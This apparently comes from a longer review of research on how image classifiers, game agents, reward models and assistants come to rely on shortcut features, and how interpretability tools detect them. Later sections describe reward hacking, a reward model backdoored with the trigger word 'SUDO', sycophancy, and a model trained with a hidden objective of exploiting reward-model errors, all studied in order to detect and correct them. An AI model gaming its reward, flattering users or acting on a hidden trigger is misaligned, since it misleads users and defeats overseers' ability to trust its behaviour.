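In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this test on three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The artefacts were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The researchers planted each artefact by adding it to the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children just before puberty.

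They then confirmed that the network relied on it. They took images without the artefact that the network had assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many moved to the class it was paired with. If $c$ is the artefact, $j$ its class and $\hat y(x)$ the network's answer for image $x$, the spurious score is

$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat y(x+c)=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

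If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The score directly measures whether the network uses the artefact.

The study covered four heatmap methods, as well as TCAV, which tests a concept the analyst names, and influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's loss on a given test image. It used three measures of reliability. The measure for known artefacts compares the faulty network's explanation of an image containing the artefact with an ideal explanation that marks only the artefact. The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and the sound network's explanations of images without the artefact. If these are very similar, they give a person who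 sees only such images no sign of the fault. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' explanations of images that contain the artefact. High similarity here means that the sound network would look faulty too.

For heatmaps, each measure is a structural similarity score, close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag with two of the four methods: the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. The last column compares the sound network's heatmap with the ideal one for the faulty network.

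| Task and method | Known artefact | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound network against the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
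| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark a tag whether or not the network relies on it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. With the gradient method on dog photos, the sound network's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal a shortcut when the image doesn't contain the artefact. The figures for guided backpropagation support this better than those for the gradient, because the two networks' gradient heatmaps were only weakly similar. A user might have noticed the difference, but heatmaps from two sound networks may differ just as much. No heatmap method reliably revealed the background blur, even when the image contained it.

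For TCAV, a radiologist labelled clinical concepts in the hand X-rays, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores distinguished the faulty network from the sound one when the researchers also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but showed no statistically significant difference with the clinical concepts alone. TCAV missed the blur even when they tested for it, but it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence functions had a similar limitation, because a user has to choose a tagged X-ray first. Given one, they ranked more tagged training images near the top for the faulty network.

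### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad (a heatmap method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), TCAV or influence functions, while a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers told one group about possible artefacts but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

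| Explanation | Uninformed, sound network | Uninformed, faulty network | Informed, sound network | Informed, faulty network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants with TCAV rejected the faulty network, and Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible artefacts. Uninformed participants never rejected it, whichever explanation they saw. However, those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a 3, a statistically significant difference from the control group's 4, while still giving the sound network a 4. Uninformed participants shown influence functions were equally doubtful about both networks, which suggests general caution more than detection.

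A hospital would probably still use a classifier with a rating of 3, so "ineffective" is a fair description for practical purposes. But the medians suggest that uninformed people detected a weak signal.

### Signs that a classifier can read

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain the evidence even if people can't see it. They also criticised the earlier measures. In a simple test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts, almost as high as ideal heatmaps (1.000).

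They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artefact they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks, and collected explanations from 70 of each. The classifier learned from these to say which kind of network had produced an explanation, and the researchers then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. In theory, with an ideal classifier and the loss measured in bits,

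$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, with 50% as the level of guessing. This gives them one scale for all types of explanation.

The tests used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and three artefacts, which were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On the flat shapes, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heatmaps and 80–89% with influential training images. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was right 99–100% of the time with heatmaps and 68–87% with influential images. Explanations based on extracted concepts did worst overall, at 57–74% across the two collections.

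Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the fault in heatmaps of images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to its class. Most surprisingly, the classifier still identified the faulty networks with at least 98% accuracy on the three-dimensional shapes, though with only 59–69% accuracy on the flat shapes.

This shows that the explanations contain some information, but it doesn't give users a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier is effectively a probe trained on explanations, and it learned from dozens of networks with the same artefact it later had to detect. Someone auditing a single network has no such examples. To help them, a classifier trained on networks that rely on stripes would have to recognise one that relies on a tag, which is a much harder test. The classifier may also have recognised some side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance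 on the artefact.

### Twelve planted triggers

Heatmaps and influence functions explain how a network handles images that the user already has. Feature-synthesis tools generate images that make the network give a chosen answer, so in principle they can reveal a cue that is missing from the user's data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested both kinds of tool on a ResNet-50 with 12 trojans, which are planted faults that each link a trigger to an unrelated ImageNet class.

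Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network label a photo "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole photo with style transfer, the technique used to make the cue-conflict images. An elephant-skin style, for example, led to the label "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network label a photo "cicada". To plant the triggers, the researchers altered or relabelled about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object. The patches then worked on 92–98% of test images, the styles on 82–100% and the objects on only 31–43%.

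They first tested 16 heatmap methods on the easy task of highlighting a patch in images that already contained one. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. This may also help explain the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, since a pasted tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature-synthesis tools, two of them new, on 1,000 participants. Each participant saw images that one tool, or all nine, had produced for the affected class, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants found the trigger no more than half the time with any single tool. The most successful tools included robust feature-level adversaries, which adjust an image generator until its pictures reliably fool the network, and SNAFUE, which searches real photos for patches that affect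 the network in a similar way. Participants did best when they saw the output of all nine tools, though the margin was not statistically significant.

Pictures of what excites individual hidden neurons were less helpful for finding the planted triggers than pictures generated for the output class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger is usually represented by a combination of neurons, and that many of the pictured neurons have little to do with it.

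No tool worked in general for the style triggers. A texture can therefore determine a network's answer on almost every photo, yet people may be unable to recognise that texture from synthesized images, even when choosing from eight options that include it.

These tests were easier than a real audit because the researchers aimed each tool at the affected class and gave participants a short list that included the trigger. An auditor would have to search 1,000 classes and think of the trigger without a list.

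### A chest drain and two AI agents

An AI agent can also replace the person who interprets the features, as in a chest X-ray experiment by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. This tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

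Fel and colleagues made this natural shortcut perfectly predictive by training on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. They kept a medical image network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to express the activations in terms of 12,288 features, and selected the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses.

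Two agents, both using the language model Claude Opus 5.5, labelled these 120 features. For each feature, they received the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. One agent was told that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain, and looked for tubes and lines. The other looked for any cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The informed agent selected 24 features. The uninformed agent selected 38, including 18 of those 24, so it found most of the tube features. It also found features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border.

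The researchers did not delete these features. They used each agent's selection to find directions in the activations and penalised the classifier for depending on them. To find the directions, they ranked 600 other X-rays by how strongly the selected features responded. Within each diagnosis, they compared the activations of the highest 40% with those of the lowest 40%. If $s(z)$ is the classifier's score for activations $z$, and $v$ is one of these directions, a simple form of the penalised loss is

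$$L = R + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)^2\big],$$

where $R$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in round brackets is the slope that TCAV measures. Because the network's activations stay fixed, they still encode the drain, but the penalty discourages the classifier from using it.

Without any correction for the shortcut, the classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3%. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result using directions from either agent's features, and the two agents' selections performed about equally well.

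The result is promising, but the experiment was less blind than it looks. Although the uninformed agent's instructions didn't mention drains, they listed medical devices among examples of suspicious cues. The researchers also used drain labels to choose the settings and to balance the 600 X-rays. The balancing matters because every patient with a collapsed lung in the original training data has a drain, so comparing patients with the same diagnosis could not have isolated the drain as a cue.

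Each combination also had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by four points in a single run. Even the balanced classifier was only slightly better than chance on its worst group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can recognise a drain among a sparse autoencoder's features than it is for any ranking of the corrections.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

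A simpler method might have found the drain too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared language-model probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features with probes trained on the original activations, across 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used held-out data to select the best method, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Adding the autoencoder probes did not consistently improve results, even when training data was scarce or unbalanced.

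The researchers also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a single autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

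The autoencoder thus led to a real discovery but wasn't necessary for making it. It may still be more convenient than a plain probe because it splits the evidence into several features, often already described, that an analyst can inspect separately, whereas a probe combines the evidence into one direction.

Those descriptions can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99) but much less well after they translated the texts into French (0.64). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

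Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common, so an autoencoder may well miss a shortcut cue that appears in few images.

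The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which part of the dictionary was random. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version scored 0.87 on automated tests of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On editing the model's factual answers, this version scored 0.73 and full training scored 0.72. High scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

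The comparison is less damning than "random" suggests, because the directions can still learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. But on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, completely fixed directions matched full training at one setting (0.70). They present their results as a criticism of the tests and do not reject sparse autoencoders. Autoencoder features did help with the profession classifier of Marks and colleagues, but the task there was to remove a known cue.

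### Planted and natural shortcuts

Planted artefacts are usually stronger than natural shortcuts. A network with a spurious score above 0.85 changes nearly all its predictions when the artefact appears, whereas a random background lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 by only 6 points. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. If so, a method that misses planted triggers is unlikely to do better on weaker, natural shortcuts.

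In other respects, a natural shortcut can be easier to find, because it normally occurs in data that developers already have. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, came across the source tag in their heatmaps without having suspected it. By contrast, the cause-for-concern measure assumes that the user sees no image with the artefact, and most of Casper's triggers would not turn up in an ordinary test set. Knowledge of the subject can also help people guess a natural shortcut, as when a doctor suspects that a classifier has learned to detect drains. It would not help anyone guess that a planted smiley means "bullfrog".

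Detection also depends on the kind of artefact. Heatmaps suit tags and patches, which have clear edges and a definite place in the image. Many natural cues, such as the sharpness of an X-ray or the texture of an animal's coat, are more like the background blur or the style triggers. The detection methods did worst on this kind of cue in the planted tests, so results for tags probably overstate how well the same methods would find a reliance on texture.

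The drain in Fel and colleagues' design is a real object in real X-rays, so it doesn't look artificial the way a pasted tag does, but its correlation with the disease is still artificial. In ordinary hospital data, some patients with a collapsed lung have no drain yet, and a classifier that relied on drains would get some of them wrong. An auditor could use those errors as a clue to the shortcut, but the experiment's training data had removed that clue.

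## Proxy features in reward models and AI assistants

It is hard to tell when a reward model or assistant relies on a proxy feature, because people disagree about what makes an answer good and because the proxies are often partly valid. A longer answer, for example, may really say more. By contrast, nobody disputes that an X-ray classifier should detect a collapsed lung rather than a chest drain, since doctors can establish whether a lung has collapsed. Video games are also easier to study because their designers set the goal and can separate it from the proxy.

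### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Further experiments suggested that they had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall behind the coin.

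Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. If the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, the probability of the path is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function. A similar sum over policies that pursue no goal gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The definition uses only behaviour, so it requires no access to hidden layers.

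An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may simply be better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without a baseline, a success rate of 59% is therefore weak evidence about the agent's goal.

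A little variety in training can be enough to stop agents from relying on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety, and kept relying on the cheese's location until the researchers had spread it over quite a large region.

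Two other mazes more closely resemble the problems with assistants. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a cue-conflict test of colour against shape, and the training data don't settle which choice is right. In the other maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. After training with scarce keys, the agent was given plenty and collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys is a proxy that is useful up to a point, as length is in an answer.

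### Coins and walls inside the network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) analyses a CNN trained to play the game CoinRun. The network has two outputs: a policy that chooses actions and a value function that predicts future reward. The researchers traced the value function back to a middle layer and summarised that layer's activations as a small number of recurring patterns. Some patterns matched objects in the game, including coins, buzzsaws and long left-facing walls. At one point, the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and its predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

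This network encoded the coin and used it to predict success. It would be tempting to conclude that it was also pursuing the coin, but the agents that ran past the coin show why this would be unsafe. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that predicts reward and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies. (The two studies used different networks and slightly different versions of the game.)

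Hilton and colleagues also edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. It then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels this way when the buzzsaws were made invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers did not edit the coin or wall features, though doing so might have shown which of them guided the agent's actions.

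Langosco and colleagues knew the proxy in advance because they had built it into the levels. Hilton and colleagues had no particular proxy in mind, and their method found the objects in the game but not the goal.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers can't write down a reward for a good answer as they can for a coin. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If $R(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

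$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}} .$$

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1, it predicts an 88% probability that a person would prefer the first. A second stage trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This stage amplifies anything that raises the score, including features that have little to do with quality. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the answers get worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression, in which training reduces many values to a single number that still reflects easily measured traits such as length or deference.

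The comparisons used to train reward models record which answer people preferred but not why. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Answer length can be a partly valid proxy for quality. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured answers from Llama-3.1-8B before and after ordinary RLHF. The average length rose from 142 to 341 tokens (words or pieces of words), and overlap with reference summaries rose from 22.8 to 24.1 on a standard scale, so the longer answers contained slightly more of what people wanted. But the researchers' own training method reached 25.0 with only 157 tokens, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

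A reward model can also be biased towards short answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that several reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to mathematical problems. Developers who assume length bias always favours long answers would correct such a model in the wrong direction.

### Preferences that flip

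*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that change a model's preference when the substance of the answers stays the same. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them in three ways. They repeatedly paraphrased the words that most influenced the score until the ranking flipped. They added a warning to the better answer ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and a reassurance to the worse one. For a reward model whose makers had built in a backdoor by training it on poisoned data, they inserted the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt.

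The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on four reward models to detect the altered pairs. For each pair, they gave a small classifier the differences between the two answers' average feature values. For a Llama-based reward model on a dataset about harmlessness, the classifier recognised paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy using autoencoder features and 50.9% using the original activations. For the added phrases, the accuracies were 93.9% and 68.9%.

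This result is much better for sparse autoencoders than Kantamneni and colleagues' result across 113 tasks. Part of the gap may arise because the autoencoder applies its nonlinear step to each token before averaging, so a feature strongly active on two or three words can still show up in the average. Averaging the original activations may hide such a feature, so a classifier that examined each token's original activations would be a fairer comparison.

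Detection shows only that the activations encode the alteration. To test whether the reward model uses the detected features, the researchers suppressed the ones that were unusually active on altered answers. They compared this with steering along a direction in the original activations and with a learned correction that adds a weighted sum of autoencoder features to the score. The table shows the share of flipped preferences that each method restored.

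| Reward model and alteration | Steering, original activations | Steering, autoencoder features | Learned correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-based, paraphrase | 8.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama-based, added phrases | 10.3% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-based, paraphrase | 28.6% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-based, added phrases | 40.8% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Poisoned, trigger word | 0.8% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

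The trigger word gives the clearest evidence that the model uses these features, since suppressing a small set of them restored nearly all the preferences. The learned correction often works better on the added phrases, but it is a new component trained on altered pairs labeled with the right ranking. Its success shows that the features contain enough information to correct the score, but doesn't show that they caused the error.

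Steering can also make a reward model much less accurate. In the Qwen-based model, suppressing the features lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.6%. Steering also replaces the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may account for some of this loss. The learned correction left accuracy almost unchanged.

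The researchers created the alterations themselves, so they knew the proxies beforehand, and they trained a separate detector for each kind. They also assumed that the alterations would not change people's preferences. But a reader could reasonably trust an answer less if it warned that it might be misleading, so not every flip caused by such a warning is clearly an error.

### Splitting the representation in two

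Yang and colleagues try to prevent reliance on proxies without specifying which proxies to avoid. Their reward model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from only the causal part. A second predictor learns to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part. Training changes the representation to make that predictor fail, while another term in the training objective requires the two parts together to preserve the original information.

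CausalRM's scores for mathematical solutions hardly varied with length. Its average scores for solutions grouped by length had a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models' averages varied much more.

To test sycophancy, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, it is the preferred one in 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of cases, so the phrase is a strong shortcut. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training with the phrase lowered the standard reward model's test accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%, and CausalRM's from 72.3% to 70.6%.

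The experiment shows that the network relies less on the planted phrase, but not that it has separated causes from proxies. Training removes from the non-causal part any information that helps predict preferences. The planted phrase does help, so this step should push it towards the causal part, where it can affect the score. A limit on how much information the causal part can hold could keep the phrase out, but InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar limit, lost 4.0 points.

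The method works without a list of proxies, but the researchers chose in advance to test it on length and the phrase. A fixed opening phrase is also a narrow measure of sycophancy, since a polite answer can begin with "Sure" and then contradict the user.

### One detector for length and sycophancy

Beigi and colleagues search for exploits by training a network, the Hacker, to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model. Another network, the Auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's last hidden layer. Some of the Hacker's answers may score highly because they are good, so the researchers need a way to choose the suspicious ones.

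They use the human comparisons as a reference. Let $C$ be the cosine similarity between two changes in the activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Let $G$ be the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers (or zero if it doesn't exceed it). The suspicion score is

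$$S=(1-C)\,G .$$

If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 1, 3 and 5, then $G=(5-3)/(3-1)=1$. A cosine of 0.9 gives a suspicion score of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.8. The answer with the lower cosine gained its extra reward by changing something other than what people preferred.

The reward model gave 500 good answers and 500 exploits almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The last hidden layer therefore contains information that the final score doesn't reflect, much as the hidden layers of a texture-biased CNN encode shape.

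Beigi and colleagues infer that the reward model represents sycophancy and length exploits in similar ways. An Auditor trained on one detected the other with an AUC of 0.75–0.77, close to the 0.79 that the length Auditor reached on length exploits. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests was much weaker, with an AUC of 0.55–0.62.

Another possible explanation is that the Auditor partly detects who wrote an answer, since the genuine examples came from the preference data and the exploits came from the Hacker. An Auditor that recognised the style of a network trained to maximise reward would also transfer from one exploit to another. The researchers ruled out a simpler shortcut, in which the Auditor only measures $C$, but this control doesn't rule out that it detects authorship.

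The Auditor is useful in training whichever explanation is right. The researchers multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's confidence $A$:

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of the reward and a confidence of 0.21 keeps 4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the sycophancy rate from 67.6% under ordinary RLHF to 36.4%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. In the transfer experiments, an Auditor trained only on length lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%.

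The Auditor doesn't need labels for each kind of exploit, but the researchers chose three known weaknesses and checked the genuine examples with task-specific measures.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model has several proxies available, removing one may shift the assistant's training towards the next. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token in an answer. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths, and the averages for the weakest and strongest penalties are below.

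| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the assistant expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the assistant became more confident and less accurate. A likely reason is that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the harm. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't identify which features in the reward model were responsible.

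The usual checks can miss such substitutions because they use a fixed set of answers. A common correction estimates how strongly the score depends on a trait $\phi$, such as length, and subtracts that part:

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-g\,\phi(x,y).$$

Because $g$ comes from the fixed set, the corrected score no longer depends on length within that set, but the correction may not work elsewhere. Training then produces different answers, in which length, confidence and agreement may be correlated differently.

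When Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

They also proved that the problem doesn't depend on the choice of test. They constructed four cases in which every measurement on the fixed answers is identical, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. Training produces a success in the first case, a success with a new bias in the second, a harmful substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by measuring both the target trait and other traits in the trained assistant's own answers. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers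 surveyed reported enough of these measurements.

Their data also show that sycophantic answers are not always longer. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, even if one Auditor can detect both exploits. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the assistant gave way to users.

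### A blind audit

In most of these studies, the researchers already knew the proxy. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find one without being told what it was. The researchers taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then showed other behaviours it had learned that reward models favour, including some that training had never rewarded. This suggests it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits.

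Four teams then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause. Three found the hidden objective by using sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

The result shows that a blind audit can succeed with enough access. It doesn't show how much sparse autoencoders helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about the errors the model was exploiting. A reward model that learns to favour length from ordinary comparisons has no such documents in its training data.

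### Sycophancy as a feature

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), Wang, Zou and Wu chose a behaviour, sycophancy, and then searched for its feature. They prompted three Qwen3.5 models to give a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. For each model, they selected the sparse-autoencoder feature whose activation differed most between the two kinds of answer.

Steering the features changed the models' behaviour. In the smallest model, steering towards sycophancy worked more often than steering away from it. Strengthening the feature made 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, while suppressing it made 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers independent.

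The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sycophantic answers while adding the feature's direction to the activations. The added signal supplies some of the sycophancy that the model would otherwise learn, so its weights have to change less. After training, the researchers removed the signal. In the largest model, the rate of sycophancy was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, a relative reduction of 62%. Subtracting the direction during training had the opposite effect. At high strengths, however, random directions reduced sycophancy in the largest model as much as the selected one did, so the reduction alone isn't evidence that the feature is specific to sycophancy.

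Wang and colleagues found that reducing sycophancy did not consistently make assistants better at refusing harmful requests. In the smallest model, refusals fell by 7.1 points even though sycophancy fell by 43.0. In the largest, refusals rose by only 1.7 points. The feature mattered more when users expressed praise, trust or disappointment while making the same requests. Under such pressure, ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers lowered the largest model's refusal rate by 27.7 points, and adding the feature during training recovered 26.4 of them.

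The researchers selected the feature using seven kinds of request, including harmful ones, so it may partly represent giving in to harmful requests. The recovery under pressure also comes from selected training settings, some of them exploratory. Even so, the results show that a feature that controls flattery doesn't necessarily control every behaviour that people call sycophantic.

### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

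A proxy can be hard to find in the training data even when developers know what they are looking for. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy in OLMo 3, a language model with public training data. Blank and colleagues had found that the model becomes much more sycophantic during a training stage called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains an assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

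Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of multiple-choice answers a model changed after being told they were wrong. A language model used to check the training data flagged sycophancy in less than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

The sycophancy likely comes from the two models that wrote most of the preference pairs. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. DPO trains the assistant to be more like the large model and less like the small one, even on prompts where neither is sycophantic. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

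The researchers next computed a direction for sycophancy from the model's activations before DPO. During DPO, they penalised the model if its preference for one answer over the other depended on this direction. The most successful version of the penalty kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved nearly all the gains from DPO. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other versions failed, as did lowering the reward for individual examples.

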